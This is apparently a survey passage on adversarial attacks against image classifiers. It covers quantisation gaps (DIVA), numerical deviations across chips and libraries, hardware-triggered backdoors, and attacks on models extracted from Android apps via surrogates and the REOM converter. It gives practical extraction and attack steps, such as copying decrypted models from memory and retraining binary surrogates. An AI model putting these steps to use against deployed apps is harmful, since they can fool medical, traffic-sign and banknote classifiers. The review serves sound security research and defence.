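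This need not conflict with *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023), in which adversarial images made against ResNet50 fooled other networks and their pruned versions about equally often. Two models can fail equally often but on different images, and DIVA needs only the images to differ. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to many images. Networks that had lost whole filters through pruning were better at resisting patterns made on other networks. This resistance to transferred patterns doesn't imply general robustness, since pruned models were vulnerable to every attack tried in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024).

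Hao and colleagues also attacked a face-recognition model that identifies 150 public figures. The original was 99.4% accurate and its 8-bit copy 99.0%. When the attacker knew both models, DIVA had a 98% success rate on 450 test photographs. For one photograph, the 8-bit model identified Nicolas Cage as Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the original recognised Cage with 93.4% confidence. Choosing the false identity was much harder, and a targeted version tested on ten people could turn each person into only 8.3 others on average.

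Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial images, made it much harder to fool the quantised model without also fooling the server's original. On an adversarially trained ResNet50, DIVA with c set to 5 fooled the quantised model alone 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for PGD. The quantised model was still vulnerable, with accuracy of only 21.77% under DIVA and 22.63% under PGD. Most images that fooled it presumably fooled the original too, so an engineer checking the original would have noticed them.

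### What the tests leave open for phones

None of these experiments ran on a phone. The ImageNet attacks ran on a server with Nvidia graphics cards, against models that simulated 8-bit rounding. Only the face-recognition test used TensorFlow Lite. Hao and colleagues describe its hardware as a resource-constrained device with the type of processor found in an iPhone, but the instructions published with their code identify it as a CloudLab server with eight ARM cores and 62 GiB of memory. The test is still useful because images made using the simulated model's gradients fooled a real integer model, but it didn't involve a phone's graphics or neural processor.

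The quantised models may also have differed more from their originals than many phone models do. Quantisation-aware training adjusted their weights over two passes through 20,000 images. Further passes made the two versions disagree more without improving accuracy, so some of the difference that DIVA exploits probably comes from the extra training rather than from rounding. Rane's lower disagreement rate for a ResNet50 quantised after training is consistent with this, though the test images were different. DIVA might do less well against a model quantised after training, but the ImageNet experiments don't test this. They also used a single perturbation limit of 8 levels (8/255), so they don't show how small a perturbation can fool the phone's copy and not the server's.

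DIVA's images escape notice only if the company doesn't run the quantised model itself. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) compared the output probabilities of float and 8-bit models on the same mammograms, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of probabilities match. When the similarity was below 0.8, the 8-bit ResNet-50 was right 30.1% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the other images. The published confidences for the altered pineapple imply a similarity of about 0.53 or less, so the same check would have flagged it. To run this check, the company would have to keep every quantised version it had shipped and know which one the user had, and even then the phone's chip might give slightly different scores.

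Rane proposes a pre-release check that takes less work: run the converted model on the 200 images that the original classifies with the least confidence. If any label changes, the two versions differ. In Rane's tests, this caught every converted image classifier that changed at least 0.5% of labels. The check can show a developer that a copy differs from its original, but it can't tell whether a particular photo is adversarial.

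As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DIVA. Rane and Kotla and Gomez both used unaltered images, so neither tested whether an attacker can still fool the phone's copy but not the server's model when a current converter produced the copy.

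## How do half precision, fused operations and different chips change the result?

Two runtimes or chips can compute slightly different scores from the same weights and the same image, because they round intermediate results at different points. The differences are usually so small that the label changes only if the model's top two classes are almost tied. Researchers have built images so close to a tie that two mathematical libraries return different labels. Nearly all of that work ran on servers and desktop computers. Nobody appears to have tested whether ordinary adversarial images succeed more or less often when a phone moves a model from its main processor to its graphics or neural processor.

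### Why the order of addition matters

Half-precision numbers have 11 significant binary digits. They can represent every whole number up to 2,048, but only the even ones between 2,048 and 4,096. The exact sum of 2,048 and 1 lies midway between two representable numbers, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2,048. The same three numbers can therefore have two sums:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048 + 1 = 2048

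2048 + (1 + 1) = 2048 + 2 = 2050

Ordinary 32-bit floating point has 24 significant bits, so adding 1 to a number can leave it unchanged only if the number is at least 16,777,216. Smaller rounding errors still occur in almost every long sum.

A convolution adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and chips group these additions differently. A simple loop computes ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, while a processor that adds two pairs of numbers at once computes (x₀ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃). Dividing the work among several cores changes the grouping again. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) squared 10,000 copies of 0.01 and added the results, which should give exactly 1. An Nvidia A100 graphics card returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905.

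### Merged operations and faster convolutions

Many runtimes merge, or fuse, neighbouring operations, which can change the result. *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (Louloudakis, 2025) lists operator fusion among the usual ways to speed up inference. The simplest case is a multiplication followed by an addition. In half precision, 3 × 683 = 2049 rounds to 2048, and adding 1 gives 2049, which rounds to 2048 again. A fused multiply-add rounds only once, at the end, and returns 2050, the exact answer.

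A converter can also fold batch normalisation into the preceding convolution by multiplying the weights by a constant in advance. Rounding the products can make the converted model differ slightly from the trained one before it processes any image.

Between graphics processors, the main cause of differences is the choice of convolution algorithm, according to Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. For three neighbouring inputs d₀, d₁ and d₂ and three filter weights g₀, g₁ and g₂, the direct method computes d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. Winograd's method saves time by computing two neighbouring outputs with four multiplications instead of six. It obtains the first output as

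(d₀ − d₂)·g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)·(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)·(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

The direct method and Winograd's give the same result in exact arithmetic, but they can differ in half precision. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 2048 and the weights are 1, 0 and 0, the direct method gives 1 and Winograd's gives 0.5, because Winograd's adds the second and third inputs and half precision rounds their sum from 2049 to 2048. The activations in a real network seldom differ this much in size, so the error is normally far smaller.

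The algorithm can even change between sessions on one machine. On Nvidia hardware, TensorFlow times each candidate algorithm once before the first inference and then uses the fastest, so the choice can change when the system is busy. Schlögl and colleagues ran the same model on the same image in 33 sessions on a P100 card and recorded six sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. TensorFlow Lite prepares a fixed sequence of operations in advance, which they say avoids some of these choices at run time.

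### Resizing and partly delegated models

Two apps can also feed different numbers to the same network because they shrink images differently. Suppose a perturbation changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels, and the app halves the width of the image. Averaging each pair of pixels reduces the perturbation to zero, while keeping every second pixel can leave changes of +8 and +8. The resizing method can therefore decide whether an attack works, even if both apps run the network identically. Eslami Abyane and Hemmati largely avoided this problem in their 2021 phone experiment by resizing the images before they computed the perturbations.

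Because a delegate runs only the operations it supports, it can introduce rounding partway through the network. In the worst case that *AI Benchmark* (2019) describes, the accelerator runs two parts of the model and the CPU runs a single operation between them. If the accelerator works in half precision, an activation of 0.1 becomes about 0.09998 when it enters the accelerator, and converting it back to 32 bits doesn't restore the lost digits. Two phones whose delegates support different operations may split the same model file at different points and therefore round different activations.

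### How large the deviations are

Schlögl and colleagues measured these effects on 75 server and desktop platforms, 64 using CPUs and 11 using graphics processors. The same trained model and image produced up to 26 different sets of output probabilities. Among the CPUs, the results differed mainly because some could process more numbers at once than others, which changes the order of addition.

To measure a deviation, they counted how many of a 32-bit number's 23 stored fraction digits matched before the first difference. If the first 15 match, the two numbers differ by less than one part in 32,000. In tests of single convolutions, agreement fell as the number of multiplications rose. At the largest sizes, the worst value in the output didn't match even in its first fraction digit. Agreement never fell that far in a complete ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose layers each need at most around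 a million multiplications. Its ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, also removed some of the deviations.

Lower precision made the platforms agree more often. Across 14 CPU configurations, the ResNet18 produced nine different outputs in 32-bit arithmetic but only three in half precision, because the coarser rounding hid many small differences. However, all the CPUs in the half-precision test used the same format. A phone may use 32 bits on its CPU and 16 on its graphics processor, so that the two differ in format as well as in the order of operations. *On-Device Neural Net Inference with Mobile GPUs* (2019) reports this combination in its speed comparison.

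Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for larger discrepancies. They assembled 100,000 test models from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them in PyTorch with random inputs. They treated two outputs a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 · |b|

With an Nvidia H200 as the reference, the table shows how many of the 87,840 models that ran on every platform exceeded this tolerance.

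| Platform | Models with a discrepancy |
|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 0.2% |
| Intel Max 1100 | 0.4% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 5.1% |
| Apple Mac M4 Pro | 14.1% |

The Mac's 14.1% figure reflects faulty operations as well as ordinary rounding. Wen and colleagues found 11 faulty operations there, including one that corrupted data when it added very wide padding. They also found operations that turned invalid values into zeros. Compiling the models, which can merge and reorder operations, changed the results of about 1.1% of models on the Mac and Huawei platforms, even among models whose results had previously agreed on every platform. The tested models were random combinations of layers rather than trained classifiers, and the Mac ran PyTorch rather than Core ML, so the 14.1% can't be used to estimate how often an iPhone would change an image's label.

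### When a deviation can change the label

Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by m in the scores before the softmax, and no score can shift by more than e. In the worst case, the top score falls by e and the runner-up rises by e. The label therefore can't change if

m > 2e

A smaller lead makes a change possible but not certain, because the two scores may shift in the same direction.

The tolerance in *Mind the Gap* is 0.0015 for a score of about 10. Shifts of that size could change the label only if the top two scores were within 0.003 of each other, as with probabilities of 14.00% and 13.96%. The golden retriever and cocker spaniel labels that an 8-bit ResNet50 confused had probabilities of 14% and 12%, a gap about fifty times as large.

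The deviations in 32-bit arithmetic are often smaller still. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, an Intel processor labelled a picture "shirt" with a probability of 0.98742348 and an AMD processor did so with 0.98742346. In another, which used an image from a deliberate search for the decision boundary, the Intel processor chose "shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011 and the AMD processor chose "coat" with 0.49999996. Label changes on natural images were rare.

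In half precision, the top score needs a larger lead to be safe, because representable numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart. Rounding the final scores can't reverse their order, but it can produce a tie, which the software must then break by a fixed rule. Rounding in earlier layers can reverse the order. The total effect depends on the network, so the 0.008 spacing alone doesn't give a safe value for e.

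An adversarial image well beyond the decision boundary should survive such shifts. Images from the Boundary attack are more likely to fail because they lie close to the boundary, though saving them as PNG files usually moves them much further than a change of chip would. On a scale from 0 to 1, one pixel level is about 65,000 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

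A numerical difference may restore the correct label of one adversarial image and cause another image to be misclassified. Only a test that counts successful attacks on both chips can show whether the classifier is more robust on one of them. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring the order of addition on graphics processors could overstate robustness by up to 4.6%, but they studied linear classifiers and networks for graph data, not image classifiers.

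Tiny deviations can also invalidate a mathematical proof of robustness. Szász (2025) points out that verification methods analyse a theoretical model of the network, which can differ from the program that runs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) rescaled an image until the verifier only just declared it safe, then searched the edge of the permitted range for an adversarial image made possible by rounding errors. This problem doesn't affect proofs that model the exact integer arithmetic of a quantised network, provided the chip follows that arithmetic.

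### Images built to make two libraries disagree

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) searched for images that the same model, with the same 32-bit weights, labels differently depending on which linear algebra library carries out its matrix multiplications. They tested OpenBLAS, Eigen, BLIS, Intel MKL, Apple Accelerate and Nvidia cuBLAS.

The search first moves an image close to the decision boundary using one library. It then gives the two libraries different target labels, one of them the correct label, and averages the gradients from both. The opposing gradients keep the image near the boundary while the search continues for a point where the libraries produce different labels. Before each test, the method rounds the image to whole pixel levels so that an ordinary file can store the result. It stops after at most 3,000 steps.

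Möller and colleagues used 1,024 images per pair of libraries for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures. They used 128 images per pair and an EfficientNetV2-S network for ImageNet. The table gives the share of searches that produced an image with two different labels.

| Pair of libraries | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CPU libraries, neither Apple's | 16% to 22% | 9% to 16% | 27% to 35% |
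| Apple Accelerate and another CPU library | 16% to 21% | 12% to 18% | 30% to 44% |
| Nvidia cuBLAS and any CPU library | 17% to 24% | 95% to 96% | 100% |

Most of the jump with cuBLAS comes from the convolutions. The CPU versions of PyTorch appear to share convolution code, so they differ only in the final dense layers, while the Nvidia version also computes the convolutions differently. The Fashion-MNIST network had no convolutions, and its success rates were almost the same whether or not one of the libraries was Nvidia's.

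Apple Accelerate ran on the CPU of a MacBook Air M2, not on a phone. The researchers had disabled Apple's GPU version because its results varied from run to run. The experiment doesn't cover Apple's neural processor (the Neural Engine) or Core ML's choice between processors.

These success rates aren't comparable with those of ordinary attacks. Möller and colleagues set no perturbation budget, gave the attacker access to the model and the libraries, and counted any disagreement between libraries as a success, even if neither label was correct. Ordinary adversarial images rarely made libraries disagree. On CIFAR-10, images from Carlini and Wagner's attack never caused two CPU libraries to disagree, and caused a CPU library and cuBLAS to disagree only 1.76% of the time.

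The regions of disagreement were also small. Between CPU libraries, they rarely extended more than 100 steps, where a step is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, 100 steps is less than two thousandths of a pixel level, so almost any further processing would move the image out of the region. Some regions between CPU libraries and cuBLAS extended up to 100,000 steps, or about 1.5 pixel levels. Adding tiny noise that depended on the image and a secret key reduced the CIFAR-10 success rate from 95.26% to zero for library pairs that included cuBLAS. This defence does not work against adversarial images that fool both libraries.

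Differences in number format are easier to exploit than differences between similar chips. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025) made images with integer pixel values whose predicted labels changed with the number format, even on the same graphics processor. MobileNetV3-Small classified one image as a frog in half precision, while its 8-bit version classified it as a plane. They could also tell an Nvidia RTX8000 from an H100, but not from the very similar RTX2080Ti.

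Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, used a perturbation budget of 0.03 and a stricter condition, that the model label the image correctly on one graphics processor and wrongly when split across two or four. As in DIVA, the search rewards a correct answer from one version and an error from the other. It succeeded on 21% to 43% of images for the two image-only models. Splitting a model across several server cards changes the order of additions and sometimes the precision, but phones don't normally run image classifiers this way.

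*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* uses the same kind of deviation but alters the model's weights, not the chosen image. The attack first moves the decision boundary close to that image. It then reorders some of the network's calculations or flips a few bits in the weights until two graphics processors classify the image differently. On five Nvidia platforms, the average success rate was at least 94%, except for one pair that gave identical results with ResNet-18. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. One more training step removed most of the backdoors. This is a supply-chain attack rather than an adversarial example, because the attacker must tamper with the model before the developer deploys it.

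### What researchers have tested on phones

There is much less evidence from phones, and most of it concerns ordinary images. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) tested five phones on the same photographs. The Huawei and Xiaomi phones agreed with each other but differed slightly from the Samsung, Pixel and Sony phones. With PNG files, all five gave the same results, so the differences probably came from how the phones decoded the other image files, not from how their processors ran the network. The researchers concluded that the processor and operating system weren't major causes of instability in their tests.

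That agrees with the small differences between server and phone that Eslami Abyane and Hemmati measured for most float models. Neither experiment compared delegates. An engineer's post, *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), discusses results that vary under Android's Neural Networks API, an interface to a phone's accelerators. The engineer describes classification as not particularly sensitive to small changes in output, but this is a practical judgement about ordinary use, not a measurement under attack.

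Google has offered TensorFlow Lite delegates for graphics processors, Qualcomm's Hexagon signal processors, Android's Neural Networks API and Core ML. LiteRT gives apps one interface to neural processors and can compile a model in advance or on the phone. No published study appears to have run the same adversarial images through TensorFlow Lite on a phone's CPU, graphics processor and neural processor. It seems that none has compared results across Core ML's compute units setting either, which controls which of an Apple device's processors a model may use.

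Such a test would need PNG files at the network's exact input size, so that decoding and resizing can't affect the comparison. It would also need a record of which operations ran on each processor, because a model that falls back to the CPU would only repeat the CPU test. Unaltered images would need to be run on every processor too, to distinguish failed model conversions from successful attacks. Computing a separate attack for each processor would show whether a lower success rate reflects robustness or only poor transfer between processors.

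## How well do attacks work on classifiers taken from real Android apps?

Attacks on classifiers from Android apps succeed most often when the attacker rebuilds the app's own model in a form that supports gradients. Researchers who did this fooled nine classifiers, some of which did not come from apps, on at least 96% of images at their largest budget. Earlier researchers developed their attacks on similar public models and fooled ten app classifiers on an average of 23% of images. Most of these tests used model files extracted from the apps, and only a few images demonstrably went through an app. To harm another person, an attacker would also have to get the altered image into the app on that person's phone.

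### How easily an attacker gets the model

An Android app is an archive that anyone can unpack, and many developers leave the model inside as an ordinary file. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) was the first large study of how apps protect their models. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), it found that 41% of apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did. Together, these figures imply that an attacker could get a model from about 80% of the apps. *Robustness of on-device Models* (Huang, Hu and Chen, 2021) cites an older survey that found protection in only 47 of 120 popular apps.

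Encryption often fails because the app has to decrypt the model before running it. An attacker who runs the app on their own phone can then copy the model from memory. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, describes several tools that do this. One tool, DeMistify, also recovers the app's code around the model. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review, reports that DeMistify could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 top apps. The same review describes a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps.

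Some developers compile the network into machine code, which leaves no model file to copy, but attackers can sometimes still recover the network. REDLC, a tool that turns such code back into a trainable network, recovered 18 common models with 99% accuracy. Attacks on the recovered models reduced the targets' accuracy by an average of 88.65%.

An attacker who copies a TensorFlow Lite model still can't get gradients from it directly. *THEMIS* (2025) describes the format as strictly read-only, which it presents as Google's precaution against attackers. TensorFlow once had an official tool for converting such files back, but *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) says it has been obsolete since version 1.9. An attacker therefore needs either a surrogate model or a new way to convert the file.

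### A public model as the surrogate

Training a network from scratch takes a lot of computing, so app developers often take a public one and retrain part of it on their own pictures. To look for these public originals, Huang, Hu and Chen downloaded 62,822 apps from image-related categories on Google Play and found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in 101 of them. Of these models, 182 came unchanged from Google's Mobile Vision framework, which left 85 to compare with the 91 models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection.

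Their first score compares the structure of two networks:

structural similarity = 2 · L_match / L_total

L_match is the length of the longest sequence of layers that occurs in the same order in both networks, and L_total is the total number of layers in the two networks. Two layers match only if their names, shapes and data types are identical. If both networks have 66 layers and share 64 of them, the score is 128 / 132, or 97%.

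For pairs that score at least 80%, a second score compares the weights:

parametric similarity = N_same / N_total

N_same is the length of the longest unbroken run of layers with identical weights, and N_total is the number of layers compared. If the developer retrained only the last two of 66 layers, the score would again be 97%. Retraining a single layer in the middle would reduce it to about 50%, although the other 65 layers would be unchanged.

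Both scores would be very low between a float model and its quantised copy, because quantisation changes the layers' data type and rounds almost every weight. The method can therefore match a quantised model to its public original only if the collection also has a quantised version of that original.

Huang and colleagues then chose ten image classifiers, all retrained from MobileNetV1 or MobileNetV2. The apps used them to identify things such as plants, products, Pokémon and skin cancers. For each classifier, the researchers ran 11 attacks on the most similar public model and tested the resulting images on the app's model. As a control, they repeated this with a randomly chosen public model. An attack counted as a success if the app's model gave a wrong label and two researchers couldn't see that the image had been altered.

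Images made on the matched model succeeded 23% of the time on average, and images made on the random model 7%. Six of the ten classifiers resisted every attack that used the random model. With the matched model, the version of BIM that limits the change to each pixel value succeeded 39% of the time, PGD 28%, FGSM 27%, DeepFool 9% and the Boundary attack 8%. The last two produce images that stop near the surrogate's decision boundary, and such images also transferred worst to quantised copies. The budgets were 0.02 for FGSM and 0.05 for BIM and PGD. Huang and colleagues don't give the scale, but if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these were about 5 and 13 pixel levels.

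The researchers tested each classifier on only ten images, which they found by hand on the internet, so one image changes a success rate by 10 percentage points. If an attack succeeds on 3 of the 10 images, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

Some of the successes may not be due to the attacks. With the random surrogate, the skin cancer classifier failed on 3 of the 10 images under ten of the 11 attacks, and the Pokémon classifier failed on 2 of the 10 under all 11. Such different attacks are unlikely to produce the same number so consistently. The classifiers more likely got those images wrong even without an attack, and Huang and colleagues don't mention removing images that the models had already mislabelled.

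These errors also affect the study's best-known result, a correlation of 0.93 between a classifier's similarity to its public model and the attacks' success against it. The Pokémon and skin cancer classifiers had the highest similarities, 96.67% and 98.46%. Subtracting each classifier's success rate with the random surrogate lowers the correlation to about 0.76. Similarity probably does help the attacker, but ten classifiers with ten images each are too few to show how much. The method required a match above 80%, yet seven of the ten listed similarities are below that, so the list probably gives the parametric score.

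Judging by the file names, at least three of the ten classifiers used 8-bit numbers. The matched attacks fooled these three on an average of 22% of images and the other seven on 23%. The sample is too small to rule out some protection from quantisation, but the results show no sign of it.

Huang and colleagues attacked models extracted from ten apps. They describe this as successfully attacking all ten apps, but they report no test inside an app or on a phone.

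### A surrogate that knows only two labels

A public model's labels often differ from the app's, so an attack on the public model may push an image across a boundary that the app's model doesn't have. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen therefore retrained the public model before attacking it. They picked one of the app's labels, such as "stop sign", and trained a binary classifier to tell pictures with that label from pictures with one other label.

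To find the right public model, they again compared structures, but with a different formula:

structural similarity = (L_total − LD) / L_total

LD is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one network into the other. This score is more lenient than the one from 2021. Two 100-layer networks with nothing in common score 50% instead of 0%, and two that differ in 40 layers score 80% instead of 60%. Huang and Chen still kept 80% as the threshold for a match.

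The attacker then uses the parametric score to estimate how much of the public model the developer retrained. In the paper's example, a developer keeps 154 of MobileNetV2's 156 layers fixed, which gives a score of 98.7%. The attacker trains the binary classifier with the same layers fixed, using images of the two labels that the app's model has classified correctly. There are usually few of these images, so the attacker adds rotated and mirrored copies. The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the binary classifier and tries the resulting adversarial images on the app's model.

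In a stronger version of the attack, the second label is the one the model most often confuses with the first. To find it, the attacker runs many pictures of the first label through the app's model and counts how often it gives each wrong label. In one example, the model recognised "no passing" signs 532 times and mistook them for one particular sign 32 times, more than for any other sign shown. The attacker trains the binary classifier on those two signs. This probably helps because a smaller change to the image is enough to make the model choose a label it already confuses with the right one.

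Huang and Chen first attacked classifiers that they had retrained from MobileNetV2 themselves. They used Clipping-Aware Noise at a strength of 20, which they chose so that people wouldn't notice the change. They attacked one label per data set, with 50 images in each test.

| Data set | Public model as surrogate | Binary surrogate | Binary surrogate with the most confused label |
|---|---|---|---|
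| CIFAR-10 | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 34% | 72% | 78% |
| Flowers | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The binary surrogate at least doubled the success rate on every data set. FGSM gave a similar result on the flowers, with 16% for the public model, 34% for the binary surrogate and 40% for the stronger version. Small differences in these tests mean little, because when Huang and Chen ran the flower test four times with the same settings, the success rate with the public model varied between 14% and 22%.

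The binary surrogate also worked when the developer had changed more of the network. When Huang and Chen retrained 60 more layers of the flower classifier, the stronger version's success rate rose from 48% to 62%. In the 2021 study, the classifiers that differed most from their public originals were the hardest to fool. That difference offers less protection when the attacker can see which layers the developer changed and retrain the same ones.

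Huang and Chen then searched 63,112 apps from Google Play and found TensorFlow Lite models in 394. Of these apps, 280 used only Google's Mobile Vision models. Among the other 114, they found 53 that had retrained a public model, and they report successfully attacking 38 of them (71.7%).

This is a percentage of apps, not images, and Huang and Chen don't say how many images had to fool an app for it to count. It also covers more than classifiers. Only 26 of the 53 apps performed image recognition, while the others located objects, divided pictures into regions or estimated people's poses, so at least 12 of the 38 successes involved these other tasks. The remaining 15 apps weren't necessarily robust. Some attacks failed because the app had no label file, and others because the researchers couldn't find enough images for a rare task such as recognising prostate cancer.

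Huang and Chen give image counts for three classifiers. Their attack fooled a skin cancer model on 47 of 50 images, a traffic sign model on 38 and a banknote model on 28. They also claim large improvements over the 2021 method, but at least one of these comparisons looks unsound. For banknotes, the stated improvement of 143.48% implies that the older method succeeded 23% of the time, which would be 11.5 of 50 images. The 23% figure is the 2021 study's average over ten other classifiers, so Huang and Chen probably never ran the older attack on the banknotes.

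Screenshots show that some altered images worked inside the apps. One app had recognised a melanoma and recommended a dermatologist. After the attack, it displayed "You have healthy skin", although the classifier's top answer was "Not recognized", at 66%. Another app read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and a third read a 500-rupee note as 2,000 rupees. Two apps that used PyTorch Mobile made similar mistakes. However, Huang and Chen don't name a phone, explain how the images got into the apps, or say whether the counts out of 50 came from the apps or from the extracted models.

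### Turning the app's file back into a model with gradients

Zhou and colleagues converted the app's own model instead of searching for a similar one. Their tool, REOM, turns a TensorFlow Lite file into a PyTorch network with the same structure and weights. It first converts the file to ONNX, a format for exchanging networks between frameworks.

The researchers collected 173,905 apps that appeared on Google Play in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 674 contained TensorFlow Lite code, and the researchers could extract 244 models from them. Existing conversion tools worked on only 16 of the models, while REOM converted 226 (92.6%).

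The most common obstacle was that ONNX keeps 8-bit weights as integers and adds an operation that converts them to floating-point values whenever the network runs. PyTorch can't calculate gradients through this arrangement. REOM does the conversion once, saves the results as ordinary floating-point weights and deletes the extra operation. Because the weights are constants, this leaves the network's output unchanged in exact arithmetic. The change resolved all 156 errors of this kind.

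Other operations had no version that supports gradients. One of them turns activations into 8-bit integers, and REOM replaces it with ordinary arithmetic:

y = clip( x / s + z, 0, 255 )

Here s is the scale, z is the zero point, and the clip function limits the result to between 0 and 255. The formula contains no rounding, so its slope is 1/s within the range instead of zero almost everywhere. Unlike the straight-through estimator, REOM's formula also leaves rounding out of the network's predictions, though at 8 bits this should usually make little difference.

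Finally, some files contained outdated operations or ones that the app's developers had written themselves. For each of these, REOM finds the supported operation with the most similar name and runs both on 100 random inputs. It replaces the original operation only if the outputs differ by no more than 0.1. This solved 6 of 24 cases, and the other 18 account for all the models that REOM couldn't convert. Zhou and colleagues could have converted every model by allowing a difference of 100, but the converted models might not have behaved like the originals.

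The converted models' outputs usually differed from the originals' by less than a thousandth of the output range, and on nine classifiers the accuracy differed by at most 1.36 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues describe the attack as white-box, but they ran it on the PyTorch version and then tested the images on the TensorFlow Lite model, so it is strictly a transfer attack with an almost perfect surrogate.

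### What the rise from 10% to 89% compares

Zhou and colleagues' main result is that REOM raised the attack success rate from 10.23% to 89.03% with perturbations a hundred times smaller. Both percentages come from PGD attacks on a single classifier trained on ImageNet. The lower rate is for a conventional surrogate with a perturbation budget of 1.0, and the higher rate is for the REOM version with a budget of 0.01. The researchers built the conventional surrogate by finding a similar public model with the 2021 method and retraining it on images they had collected.

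The full tests covered nine classifiers, some from the 2021 study and some from TensorFlow Hub, so some may not have come from an app. Zhou and colleagues used 848 images for the fruit classifier and sampled 10,000 for each of the others. They counted only images that the target had labelled correctly. The table gives the success rates of untargeted PGD.

| Classifier | Conventional surrogate, budget 0.01 | REOM, budget 0.01 | Conventional surrogate, budget 1.0 | REOM, budget 1.0 |
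|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.56% | 89.03% | 10.23% | 99.65% |
| Plants | 2.64% | 72.31% | 41.40% | 99.92% |
| Cassava diseases | 1.31% | 57.97% | 30.86% | 99.87% |
| Birds | 1.30% | 56.00% | 27.72% | 99.49% |
| Insects | 0.62% | 41.82% | 23.89% | 96.27% |
| Fruit | 0% | 2.90% | 4.02% | 99.55% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 1.91% | 3.02% | 100.00% |
| Plant diseases | 0% | 0.80% | 1.96% | 100.00% |
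| Sign language | 0% | 0.60% | 12.42% | 100.00% |

At the smaller budget, the attack worked far better on the ImageNet classifier than on any other. The claim that REOM succeeds more often with a hundredth of the perturbation holds for five of the nine classifiers. On the other four, REOM at 0.01 did worse than the conventional surrogate at 1.0.

REOM did better in every row when the two methods were compared at the same budget, which is the fairer comparison. At a budget of 1.0, it fooled every target on more than 96% of images, while the conventional surrogate never exceeded 42%. In targeted attacks, PGD produced the chosen wrong label on 72% to almost 100% of images with REOM, compared with at most 11% with the conventional surrogate. These results support Zhou and colleagues' argument that earlier studies underestimated the risk to app models.

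The size of the perturbations is much less clear. Zhou and colleagues give the budgets as ℓ2 distances, which measure the length of the whole perturbation. For a 224 by 224 image with values from 0 to 1, a length of 0.01 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about 0.007 pixel levels. Saving the image as a PNG would erase that change. The same budget could change only six of the 150,528 values by a full level. It would be surprising if such small changes fooled an ImageNet classifier 89% of the time. In the 2024 tests of direct attacks on quantised networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average length of 0.111 even on a float CIFAR-10 network.

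Perhaps the budget limited each pixel value instead. The instructions published with the code (zhoumingyi, *REOM*) include an example with a budget of 0.01 but don't name the type of distance. As a limit per value, 0.01 would be about 2.6 levels, a much more plausible size. But a budget of 1.0 would then let the attacker replace the whole picture, and it is hard to see how the conventional surrogate could still have failed on 90% of the ImageNet images. Neither reading fits all the results well.

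This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison at equal budgets, but it matters for a real attack, where the altered image must still work after being saved as a file. If the distances are lengths on a scale from 0 to 1, only the budget of 1.0 produces changes close to the smallest a file can store, averaging about 0.7 levels per value. The tests can't settle whether a real attack would work because they didn't involve an app or a phone. The published instructions run everything on an Ubuntu workstation or in a Docker container.

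### Substitutes trained from the app's answers

An attacker who can't identify or convert the model can still run the app and record its outputs. Cao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Black-box Attacks on Deep Learning Apps*, modified Android apps to collect pairs of inputs and outputs, then trained a surrogate model on these pairs. This method doesn't require knowing the network's structure.

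To cover as many models as possible, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected 245 from 62,583 apps for *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning*. Existing attack algorithms could directly attack only 16 of them (6.53%). For models that they had to treat as black boxes, the researchers worked out what each one was for, assembled suitable training images and trained a substitute. This raised the total to 116 models (47.35%). The initial figure was probably low because the algorithms couldn't work with the models, not because the models were robust.

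An attack can also fail if the attacker doesn't know how the app prepares a picture for the network. In *Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2022) therefore reconstructed the model, with gradients, and the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs. They tested reconstructions of 100 different models from commercial apps, rather than the models in the apps themselves, and found robustness problems in 56%.

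The percentages from these studies can't be ranked because Deng et al. and Wu et al. counted vulnerable models, while Zhou et al. counted misclassified images. A model can count as vulnerable even if it classifies most altered images correctly.

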